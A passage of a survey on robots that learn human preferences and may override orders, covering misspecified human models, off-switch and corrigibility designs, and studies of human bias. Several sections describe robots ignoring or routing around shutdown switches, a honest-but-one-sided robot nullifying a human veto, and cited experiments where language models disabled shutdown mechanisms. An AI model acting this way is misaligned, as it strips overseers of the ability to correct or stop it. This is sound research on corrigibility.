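In both sets of simulations, the person behaves exactly as the robot assumes. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the owner follows the exponential rule and cares about the same ten features that the robot can see. Benavoli and colleagues draw people's utilities from the kind of distribution the robot starts with, and the robot knows how large their errors are. The results can therefore confirm the mathematics and show how fast the robot learns, but they are not evidence that a robot would infer real people's preferences correctly. Milli and colleagues write that "humans are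 not truly noisily rational", and in their runs with missing features the robot sometimes does worse than an obedient one. Benavoli and colleagues think a robot and a person are unlikely to share starting beliefs in practice, and leave the effect of differing beliefs to future work.

Milli and colleagues also draw new features independently in every round. This makes learning easier for the robot, because the owner's orders soon give it information about every part of θ. If someone drives the same route every day, her orders reveal little about what she wants elsewhere, no matter how many she gives. A bad override also cannot do lasting damage in the simulation, whereas a car that wrongly ignores an order to brake may crash and have no chance to learn from the mistake.

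Finally, in the simulation, an override affects the owner only through the difference in value between the two actions. She is never startled or annoyed, and she never stops using the robot. At β = 2, the robot eventually overrides a little over half of her orders and gains about 2.5 per override. If being overruled harmed her by more than that, she would be better off with an obedient robot. The simulated robot overrides her for any gain, however small, but one that took this harm into account could still keep part of the advantage by overriding only her worst mistakes.

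## Simulations and counterexamples with a wrong model of the human

In the simulations so far, people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. Milli and colleagues also studied robots that assume the wrong noise level or have the wrong list of features.

### A wrong noise level

A noisily rational person's orders depend on θ and the noise level β only through the ratio θ/β. If the maximum likelihood robot assumes twice the true noise level, its estimate of θ doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the same action has the highest estimated reward. Milli and colleagues use this to prove that the robot takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes.

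The posterior-mean robot also has a prior that limits how strong people's preferences are likely to be, so it cannot rescale θ to compensate for a wrong β. In the market where 30 percent of buyers are cautious and the gap in value is 2, the odds that an owner is cautious start at 3 to 7, and each order to slow down multiplies them by exp(2/β). The table shows how many more orders to slow down than orders to keep speed the car must receive before it slows down.

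| Noise level the car assumes | Lead needed with the posterior mean | Lead needed with maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 |

If the owner's noise level is 4, a posterior-mean car that assumes 1 slows down too readily, and one that assumes 10 takes too long to obey her. The maximum likelihood car avoids both errors, but it always acts on a lead of one order when it should wait for two. In the long run, all of these cars choose whichever speed she orders more often, so a wrong noise level only delays the right answer.

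Milli and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well in practice. This popular method is the same as maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1.

The proof requires that θ can have any length. Suppose the maximum likelihood car considers only two types of owner: cautious ones, who value going slowly 4 more than keeping their speed, and others, who value keeping their speed 1 more than going slowly. The car receives two orders to slow down and one to keep its speed. It slows down if it assumes a noise level of 4 but keeps its speed if it assumes 1, because at a noise level of 1 a cautious owner would order it to keep its speed less than 2 percent of the time.

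The noise level also has to be the same in every situation. Suppose an owner gives quiet and speed a weight of 1 each. Her noise level is 1 in town, where her routes differ only in quiet, and 2 on motorways, where they differ only in speed. A robot that assumes a noise level of 1 everywhere will conclude that speed has a weight of only 0.5, and further orders on the same roads will not correct this. If the robot is then offered a route with 3 more units of speed and 2 fewer of quiet, it will calculate a loss of 0.5 and turn the route down, even though it is worth 1 more to her.

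### Missing and irrelevant features

In the feature experiments, the owner always cares about 10 features, but the robot sees from 1 to 20. A robot that sees fewer than 10 is missing some that matter to her, and any beyond 10 are irrelevant. The robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, and the other settings are the same as before.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing features obeys less than it would with the right model. Its autonomy advantage can be negative, in which case the owner would be better off with an obedient robot. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the right model, but its advantage is still positive and rises to the same limit.

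The settings allow us to estimate where the advantage ends up. The owner's orders are worth about 3.3 on average in every row.

| Features the robot sees | Average worth of its choices in the long run | Limit of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 | about 0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 20 | 4.75 | 1.4 |

So a robot can lack a few features and still choose better than this owner, whose noise level is 2. It can lack fewer when her orders are better, so missing features do the most harm to people who give good orders. At a noise level of 1, her orders are worth 4.3, and the robot needs to see at least nine of the ten features to do better. At a noise level of 5, two are enough.

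Missing features reduce obedience from the first round because they leave fewer orders that would be optimal for at least one value of θ. Only two of the ten actions qualify when the robot's model has one feature, compared with an average of about 5.5 with two features, about 8.2 with three, and practically all of them with ten. In later rounds, the robot treats any order it cannot reconcile with its estimate of θ as a mistake, even if the human gave the order because of a feature missing from the robot's model.

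Irrelevant features have the opposite effect, because a robot with more weights to adjust can find weights that fit more of her orders. As orders accumulate, the weights on the irrelevant features shrink towards zero. The extra features do slow learning, and a robot with 20 features needs roughly twice as many orders as one with 10 to reach the same accuracy. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

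A missing feature can make a perfectly rational person seem to make mistakes. The earlier owner's orders were right 80 percent of the time. Suppose another owner's orders are always right, but on 20 percent of trips there are children near the road whom the car cannot detect. Without children, going fast is worth 1 to her and going slowly is worth −1. With children, going slowly is worth 1 and going fast is worth −10. She therefore orders the car to go fast on 80 percent of trips and slowly on the rest.

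The car receives the same mix of orders as it would from an owner who prefers to go fast and is wrong 20 percent of the time. If it assumes that error rate, it will wrongly grow more confident that it has such an owner as orders accumulate, and it will eventually override every order to go slowly. It expects to gain 0.4 per trip by doing so, but the true A is −0.2 × 11, or −2.2.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same limitation in a method for detecting missing features. The robot can mistake something outside its model for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially if the model is flexible enough to explain most behaviour. So although extra features make a robot more obedient early on, they can make it harder for the robot to detect that another feature is missing.

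### Obeying first and then testing the model

Milli and colleagues propose a repair based on their theorem about first orders. With the right ten features, the maximum likelihood robot should obey almost any first order, so if it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably wrong. The repaired robot works as follows:

1. It obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each of these orders, it fits θ to that order alone and checks whether the ordered action comes out best.
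3. It calculates the share of the ten orders that pass this check.
4. If the share is clearly below 1, it keeps obeying for good. Otherwise, it fits θ to all the orders so far and starts acting on its own estimate.

In the simulations, this robot earned more than the unrepaired one when features were missing and as much when no features were missing. The test relies on a property of the maximum likelihood robot, and Milli and colleagues do not know of an equally simple test for the posterior-mean robot.

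Carey objects that a robot can get a perfect score on this kind of test and still be dangerous. In the counterexample, a person chooses between a better action and a worse one in every round and always orders the better one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action. The robot sees each order as a request for the only action it recognises, so it predicts every order correctly and passes the test. From then on it decides for itself, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the worse version, so its losses grow without limit. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

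This requires the robot to carry out her orders correctly and to confuse the two actions only when it plans for itself. That could happen if different parts of its program handle orders and planning.

The test can also miss the problem it was designed to find. A robot that sees only one of the ten features will almost certainly fail, but one that sees three will pass all ten checks at least about one time in seven. After passing, it loses about 0.9 per round by acting on its own estimate. The car that cannot detect children always passes because it has only two speeds, and either can be the best choice for some owner, so every order makes sense by itself. The owner's orders conflict only with each other, and the test never compares them.

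*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes a more gradual approach. The robot assesses each correction as it arrives and learns less from those that its features explain poorly. In experiments, this considerably reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections while preserving performance with relevant ones. But a robot that learns less from an order may also fail to obey it. For example, a car whose features cannot explain an order to slow down might leave its estimate unchanged and keep driving fast.

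### A reward function with the wrong sign

In the examples so far, the robot has misunderstood the person. Carey instead considers a game in which the robot's own reward function has a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. In this game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one.

| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
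| True reward if θ = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| True reward if θ = 1 | −50 | 1 |
| Faulty reward if θ = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty reward if θ = 1 | 54 | 1 |

The robot has a 10 percent chance of having the faulty function, and its model does not account for this possibility. The human knows θ and gives the robot an order before it acts. A robot with the right function learns θ from the order and chooses well. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because that action scores higher under its function for both values of θ. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

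There is a 5 percent probability that the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human's reward is then −50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected reward of the game is negative whatever orders she gives. With the best possible orders it is −1.05, compared with 1.5 for an obedient robot.

Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot has started the risky action does not help by itself. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can always order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, so the expected reward is 0.9. She can raise the expected reward to 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and shutting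 the robot down only when it takes that action against her order.

Without the hard-coded shutdown, the game has a positive expected reward only if the chance of a faulty function is below about 6 percent. Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they are not evidence of how often such faults occur. The blog post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but it still treats wrong models as a real problem. A robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may ignore her request for chocolate, perhaps because it thinks she is embarrassed by her plain tastes.

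Methods differ in how much must work correctly to keep people safe. The proofs about learning robots require an accurate prior, an accurate reward function and a correct way of telling actions apart. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should instead depend on one small module that programmers can verify, so that it still works when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

### Robots that route around the switch

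A hard-coded shutdown works only if the robot reaches a point where the human can order it to shut down. Carey adds a third action that skips that point but leads to the same outcome as the risky action. A faulty robot chooses the third action to avoid a shutdown order it would have to obey, so the human again faces a 5 percent chance of losing 50.

Designers could try to remove the robot's reason for the detour by rewarding it for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot has a reason to shut itself down even when its reward function is right, and the human gets 0.

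A subtler approach is to give a robot that shuts down the same reward it would have expected from carrying on from the switch, so that it loses nothing by obeying. This works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward, and the human can again expect 0.9. But if the detour slightly increases the robot's reward, for example because the robot can use parts of the switch for something else, the faulty robot takes the detour and the expected reward is negative again. Designers could keep adjusting the shutdown reward so that the robot is always exactly indifferent, but it would then have no preferred action. If the human broke every tie, she would be making all of these decisions, which defeats the purpose of letting the robot act on its own judgement.

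Carey concludes that the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the shutdown module, and a small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not provide one.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a more optimistic view of robots that do not always defer. In its examples, a robot that ignores a shutdown order usually waits or looks for another plan, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human refused. This may prevent the worst outcomes when the robot learns correctly from a refusal. Carey's faulty robot, however, carries out the action the human tried to stop.

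### Making deference more important than the task

Another way to avoid relying on the robot's estimate is to make deference a goal that always outweighs the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proposes a robot with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward asking permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The robot adds up the scores, giving the most weight to asking permission.

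Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the score for irreversible effects is 0 or −1. The weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Asking permission scores 1 and not asking scores −1, so with a weight of 43, asking gains 86. It can lose at most 44 in truthfulness, 21 in irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so the robot always asks.

Nayebi proves that in a single round this holds for any pattern of human error and for any division of knowledge between the robot and the human. Asking has a value of its own here, whereas in the original off-switch game the robot asks only if it expects the answer to be useful. A sign error in the task score would not change the result, because the score would still lie between −10 and 10. The faulty robot would ask before taking the risky action, and the human could refuse. But the design does not protect against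 an error in the score for asking.

The proof also allows for small errors in what the robot has learned. The abstract describes them as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. That is much harder to guarantee, because a robot can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.1 from learning and planning would allow a failure rate of up to 23 percent. Larger gaps between the weights would lower this maximum failure rate.

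The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds because the robot might give up some of its score now to gain more later. The theorem rules this out only if the robot cares little enough about the future. Nayebi notes that raising the weight on asking prevents this trade only if each round counts for less than half as much as the one before. But the other safety scores must meet similar conditions at the same time, and every weight adds to what the robot might gain later. To meet all the conditions together, each round must count for less than a tenth as much as the one before, unless designers also limit later rewards. Even at one tenth, the bound on failures over five rounds multiplies the error by about 11,000.

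Honesty does not fully protect the human either. The robot sends whichever true, low-impact message it expects to bring the highest task score, given how she will respond. If the task score is faulty, this could be a one-sided message that persuades her to allow something harmful. *The Veto Variable* describes the extreme case, in which people formally keep their veto but can never use it.

### Ranking shutdown orders above everything else

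In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues apply the same idea to shutdown orders alone. They want a robot that shuts down if the human orders it to, stays on if she does not, and otherwise does its task well. Its preferences about the task and its preferences about shutting down should not depend on each other.

The robot's total score is then provably the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for being on or off. The robot can meet the requirements only if the second part depends on what the human has ordered. One solution is to give the robot a bonus for following the human's orders about shutdown.

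The bonus for obeying must be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If the robot could gain up to 10 per task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task but not for three, and no finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus does not work either, because the robot would give every option that complies the same infinite score and could not tell good options from bad ones.

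Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a *lexicographic* ranking. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and compares their value for the task only to break ties. No amount of success on the task can then make up for disobeying. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean.

Telling a robot to put shutdown first may not be enough to produce the same ranking. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence over a user's messages.

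The proof assumes that the human's instruction is fixed before the robot moves. It therefore covers a robot that has received a shutdown order, but not one that avoids receiving it, as the robot does in Carey's game with the detour.

Strict rankings also work badly for goals that a robot cannot be certain of meeting. If "do not kill" comes first and the robot follows it literally, it can never drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown easier to rank first because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. For example, an autopilot can safely switch off if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

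### When the order is the mistake

Both designs give up some of the value a robot could provide by overriding mistaken orders. For example, asking Alice about the hotel worth −10 to 90 left her 1.55 worse off on average when she erred 5 percent of the time, and always obeying gave up about 1.4 per round in the ten-feature simulation. A robot that always asks can still use what it has learned to choose its proposals, so it may give up less than one that only takes orders.

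Nayebi gives an example in which a robot that defers perfectly still makes the human worse off. The proposed action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The robot asks, gets approval and acts, so the human loses 2. She would have lost 1 if the robot had switched itself off without asking.

Nayebi also proves that, in a single round, the robot on average benefits the human or at least does no harm, under two further assumptions. Switching off must be worth at least 0 on average, and the human must stop every action that she should expect, given what she knows, to be worse than switching off. The second assumption rules out mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. A human who refuses everything satisfies it, but gets only the value of switching the robot off.

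Benavoli and colleagues assume that people can make mistakes about the task but not about shutdown. They reason that the choice to shut a robot down is simple enough for anyone to understand. But a person who fully understands a switch can still press it by accident, like the child who turns on manual driving, or because she has misread the situation.

We can use Carey's game to compare the cost of such mistakes with the benefit of a switch that always works. Suppose the robot cannot avoid the switch and the human's first order is always right, but she makes the wrong decision about shutdown with probability m. Let q be the probability that the robot is faulty. The switch saves her 50 if θ is 1, the robot is faulty and she decides correctly. It costs her 2 if θ is 0 and she shuts the robot down by mistake. Each value of θ has a probability of one half, so the switch is worth having if

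25q(1 − m) > m

If the human makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, the switch is worth having as long as the chance of a faulty robot is above about 0.2 percent. If she is wrong 20 percent of the time, that chance must be above 1 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the loss from a mistaken shutdown. If that loss were 50 instead of 2, as it might be for a car that stopped dead on a motorway, a person who is wrong 5 percent of the time would benefit from the switch only if the chance of a fault were above 5.3 percent. A robot that ranks shutdown first obeys in either case, so its designers have to weigh these risks in advance. They can also reduce the loss, for example by having the car pull over before it stops.

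## Studies of how people choose, and what they imply for the robot's threshold

Every threshold so far depends on a model of how people err. In the noisily rational model, people choose the best option more often than any other, and how often they choose one option over another depends only on the values of the two. Studies have found exceptions to both predictions, and these exceptions shift the point at which a robot should stop obeying.

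### Routes that are nearly the same

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 80 people online to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group could pass on the left or the right, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group had the same route on the left but three similar routes on the right, all equally long. The noisily rational model treats these as four separate options, so it predicts that 23 percent of the second group will go left, but 41 percent did.

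Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that gives an option less weight the more alternatives resemble it. The three routes on the right then count as roughly one, so the prediction stays at 47.5 percent. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be from about 26 to 57 percent. That range includes LESS's prediction and narrowly excludes the older model's.

With these four routes, a noisily rational robot infers that anyone who goes left more than a quarter of the time prefers the left. If the second group were one person, the robot would conclude that the left route was worth about 0.7β more to her than any route on the right, even though the first group slightly preferred the right. It would then override her when she ordered it to go right.

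The error also affects how much the robot learns from a single order. Suppose β is 1, the gap in value is 2, and people treat the three similar routes as one. An order for either side should multiply the odds in favour of that side by 7.4. The noisily rational robot instead multiplies them by 16.5 after an order for the left and by only 3.3 after an order for the right, so one order of each kind leaves it favouring the left by 5 to 1. It therefore starts overriding orders for the right too early and orders for the left too late.

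Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The robot cannot consider every possible movement, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with one demonstration and samples of up to 100 alternatives, the robot's conclusions varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the older model. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the older model was more consistent. They suspect that a few unusual demonstrations dominated its estimate, in which case its consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

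### Choices that involve risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late, which carried a smaller fine. In one version the light turned red only 5 percent of the time, so accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped.

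No noise level can explain this result. The noisily rational model predicts that at most half of people will choose the worse of two options, and it predicts half only when they choose completely at random. Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people can give small probabilities too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. It predicted the drivers' choices better. In a second study, people stacked cups with a robot arm that used one of the two models to anticipate their next move. They worked more efficiently with the arm that used prospect theory, and they preferred it.

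One finding supports the older model, in which people are noisily rational. People were most likely to choose badly when the options had similar expected rewards. So a robot still has some reason to defer when the stakes are high, unless the risks are of a kind that people misjudge.

If the robot assumes at the light that its owner cares only about the fines, it treats her order to stop as a mistake and may drive on. If it instead infers her values from her orders, it obeys but misjudges those values. Suppose the fine for being late is $50. An owner who usually stops to avoid a 5 percent chance of a ticket seems to value avoiding the ticket at $1,000 or more. The robot might later spend $800 of her money to avoid a certain $500 ticket, and override her objections.

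### Estimating the noise level instead of fixing it

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated a separate noise level for each kind of feedback. They gave people a reward function that the robot already knew and measured how well people acted on it.

Their study had seven participants. Each received five reward functions, which assigned points to the colours of tiles on a grid. For each function, they steered a piece across the grid five times and compared five pairs of routes. Steering was difficult because the piece moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. The researchers estimated the noise level from four of the functions and then had the robot infer the fifth.

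The estimated noise level gave better results than the default of 1 when the robot learned from steering (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). But all 35 trials came from the same seven people, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 would normally imply. The paper reports how well the robot inferred the rewards but not the participants' noise levels, so designers can't get a typical human value from it.

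In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much. A robot that assumes too little treats mistakes as strong evidence, while one that assumes too much mainly stays unsure for longer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found the same in 2026 with simulated experts, where a robot with little data did best when it assumed more noise than there was.

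A robot can assume the wrong noise level without moving its override point. If the car in the snow starts with even odds and learns only from orders, it stops asking once one speed has received two more orders than the other, whatever noise level it assumes. A wrong noise level makes the car misjudge the reliability of past orders and of the next answer by the same factor, so the two errors cancel out.

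This no longer works if the car learns from two kinds of evidence. Suppose the owner's driving has a noise level of 4, her answers to the car's questions have a noise level of 1, and the two speeds differ in value by 2. If the car assumes a noise level of 1 for both, it stops asking when one speed is two demonstrations ahead, because it is then 98 percent sure. It should be only 73 percent sure, and should still ask because her answer would be right 88 percent of the time. It should keep asking until one speed is five demonstrations ahead. Stopping at two lowers the value she gets by about 0.30 per trip.

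Later work lets the noise level vary in other ways. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes it depend on the situation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the noise level together with the reward. This requires fixing part of the noise function in advance, because strong preferences and reliable choices would otherwise be indistinguishable.

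*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets the noise level separately for each comparison. A language model judges whether the rater's chosen answer looks biased, and if it does, training gives that choice less weight. Because the judgment depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, a choice that avoids a common bias keeps full weight. In tests where biased labels outnumbered sound ones by three to one, the method produced models that more often preferred the unbiased answer. These labels were artificial, so the tests do not show how well the method works with real raters.

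Another limit of the method is that it can ignore a biased choice but cannot count it as evidence for the opposite one. If biased labels outnumber sound ones three to one on the same comparison, each biased label must carry less than a third of the weight of a sound one for the reward model to favour the right answer. The judge needs help with this weighting, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which its verdicts were systematically backwards.

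### A bias that looks like noise

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. A robot that treated these people as noisily rational could end up with a worse estimate of their preferences than it had before observing them.

An owner's electric car is low on charge every evening. Stopping to charge makes that evening worse by 1 but the next morning better by 3, so it is worth 2 more to her than driving straight home. But when she gives the order, she counts the next morning's benefit at only a fifth of its value, so driving home seems better by 0.4. With a noise level of about 0.47, she orders the car to drive home 70 percent of the time and to charge the rest of the time.

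The car assumes that its owner is equally likely to be one of two types, each of which prefers a different option by 2. It also assumes that both types order the option they prefer 70 percent of the time and that their mistakes are random. It therefore follows the majority of the owner's orders so far, and obeys the current order if there is a tie.

| Round | Orders the car overrides | Share of overrides that are mistaken | A that the car expects | True A |
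|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21% | 70% | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 25% | 77% | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 21 | 30% | 96% | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Limit | 30% | 100% | 0.6 | −0.6 |

As the orders accumulate, the car overrides more of them, and more of its overrides are mistaken. Eventually it overrides every order to charge, and these are exactly the orders she gets right. The benefit the car expects from overriding her is exactly as large as the harm it does. As with the car that could not detect children, more orders of the same kind cannot reveal the problem.

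A test like Ghosal and colleagues' could reveal it. If the car already knew that charging was better, it would see that she orders the better option less than half the time. The best-fitting noise level would then be infinite, so the car would learn nothing from her orders. With its even prior, it would obey all of them, and A would be 0. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, estimating the noise level also helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimistic ones, whose behaviour no single noise level fitted well.

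A car with the right model of her bias could do even better. Suppose a different owner loses 3 by charging in the evening and saves only 1 the next morning. With the same bias and noise level, this second owner would order the car to drive home more than 99 percent of the time, so a single order to charge would almost settle which owner the car has. After such an order from the owner in the table, the car would always charge, overriding 70 percent of her orders and gaining her 1.4 per trip.

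Chan and colleagues found that biased people can reveal more about their preferences than rational people do, if the robot models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, a driver had one of four preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever their preference, so the robot could only guess, giving the true preference a probability of about 25 percent. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. With a correct model of this driver, the robot typically gave the true preference a probability of about 50 percent. In many other simulations, a robot given the type of bias but not its strength still inferred preferences better than one that assumed random noise.

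But the car cannot tell from orders alone whether its owner is biased. An unbiased owner who finds charging a slight nuisance, worth −0.4 to her overall, would give the same orders as the short-sighted one. If the car corrected for a bias she didn't have, it would override 70 percent of her orders and make her worse off by 0.28 per trip. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because researchers cannot observe what real people want either.

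Other systematic errors make the robot count the same evidence twice. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model people who keep making the same kind of mistake, and their model adapts to a person during a single session. If an owner is right 80 percent of the time and her mistakes are independent, two matching orders should raise the car's confidence about her preference to 94 percent. If she simply repeats her mistakes, the second order adds no evidence and the car's confidence should stay at 80 percent. A car that assumes independence will therefore start overriding her too early. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant estimates a person's cognitive limits while it helps her. It also applies a penalty to every intervention, so it needs a larger expected gain to step in.

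### How far an error in the model carries

No model of human behaviour is exact, so designers need to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. However small the error allowed in the model of the human, a possible human can stay within it and still lead the robot to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this human by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, and real errors are unlikely to fall that way.

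The encouraging result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in θ. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter grows, it must keep becoming less likely. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2K/c, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed behaviour is from the true behaviour, and c measures how strongly the log-probability curve bends.

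This bound suggests a safety margin for overrides. As in the repeated game, an error of ε in θ makes the robot misjudge the difference in value between two actions by at most 2εB, where B is the greatest length of a feature vector. The robot should therefore override only when it calculates a gain larger than that. The bound limits ε to √(2K/c) on average, so halving this limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The limit does not shrink as orders accumulate, so the robot should not reduce the margin just because it has watched someone for longer. However, designers rarely know K or c.

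Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. People did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. They then gave the robot a series of models of the player, from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the robot's estimate. The test covers one game and an average of ten people, so it does not show how well one model would fit each of them.

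### People who act and people who teach

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if she just pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she chooses actions that inform the robot. If grass and pavement are equally good to walk on, a literal person may take either, while a pedagogic one walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, while a pedagogic robot, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call pragmatic, assumes that she is teaching. If she walks on the pavement, the pedagogic robot therefore treats this as a strong sign that the grass is off limits.

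Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, because she adapts her behaviour to that robot. A literal person, in turn, does at least as well with the literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

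They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with eight possible reward functions. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others, the teaching group, also earned the points of a learner who would see their route. The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately in both groups, although the difference was not significant in the teaching group. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 percent of that group better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, too small a drop to explain the result.

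Giving the pedagogic robot a more predictive model did not help either. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observations, where one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does but is worse at identifying the goals. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where it should be 2, which would reverse the conclusion.) Their result is compatible with the bound that Hong and colleagues prove, because an upper limit on the error can fall while the error itself rises.

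Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot. In their block game, the low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block first and the robot places the last one. If the robot starts out 70 percent sure of the tall shape and the human does not make mistakes, the two robots build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
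|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 70% | 65% |
| Pedagogic person | 70% | 100% |

As before, the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever she does. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side as a request for the low shape, so it is wrong half the time when a literal person wants the tall one. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better on average than the literal robot if more than one person in seven is teaching.

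Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person achieve the best possible result when every goal has its own signalling moves and the person loses nothing by using them. The person can then bring about any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. The robot therefore responds to her actions, but the theorem does not cover whether it would ask for permission or accept being switched off.

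The guarantee also holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. Suppose each correct block scores 1, each wrong one scores −1, and the person's choices have a noise level of 1. If she also expects a literal robot with a noise level of 1, a block at the side leaves the pragmatic robot 51 percent sure of the tall shape, so it still overrules her when she wants the low one. If her own noise level is 0.5 instead, the same move makes the robot 66 percent sure of the low shape, and it follows her.

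## Experiments in which people work with an assistant that may override them

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick gives it a stream of small orders, many of them slightly off because the joystick is a clumsy control. Roboticists have therefore built arms that infer what the person is reaching for and adjust the movement accordingly. Experiments with these arms show how people respond when a machine acts on its own estimate of what they want.

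### Blending a command with a prediction

In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, described this kind of help, usually called shared autonomy, with one formula:

movement = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's choice

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot ignores her input. At values in between, the robot partly overrides her. For example, if she steers left and the robot would go right at the same speed, the arm moves slowly left at α = 0.3, stops at 0.5 and moves slowly right at 0.7.

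Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to control a robot by moving their own arms, and to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The robot's confidence in its prediction grew as the person got closer to the predicted object. In a timid mode, α rose with confidence but never far enough to take control away. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The robot aimed for the correct object in half of the tasks, and in the rest for whichever object was nearest, which at first was the wrong one.

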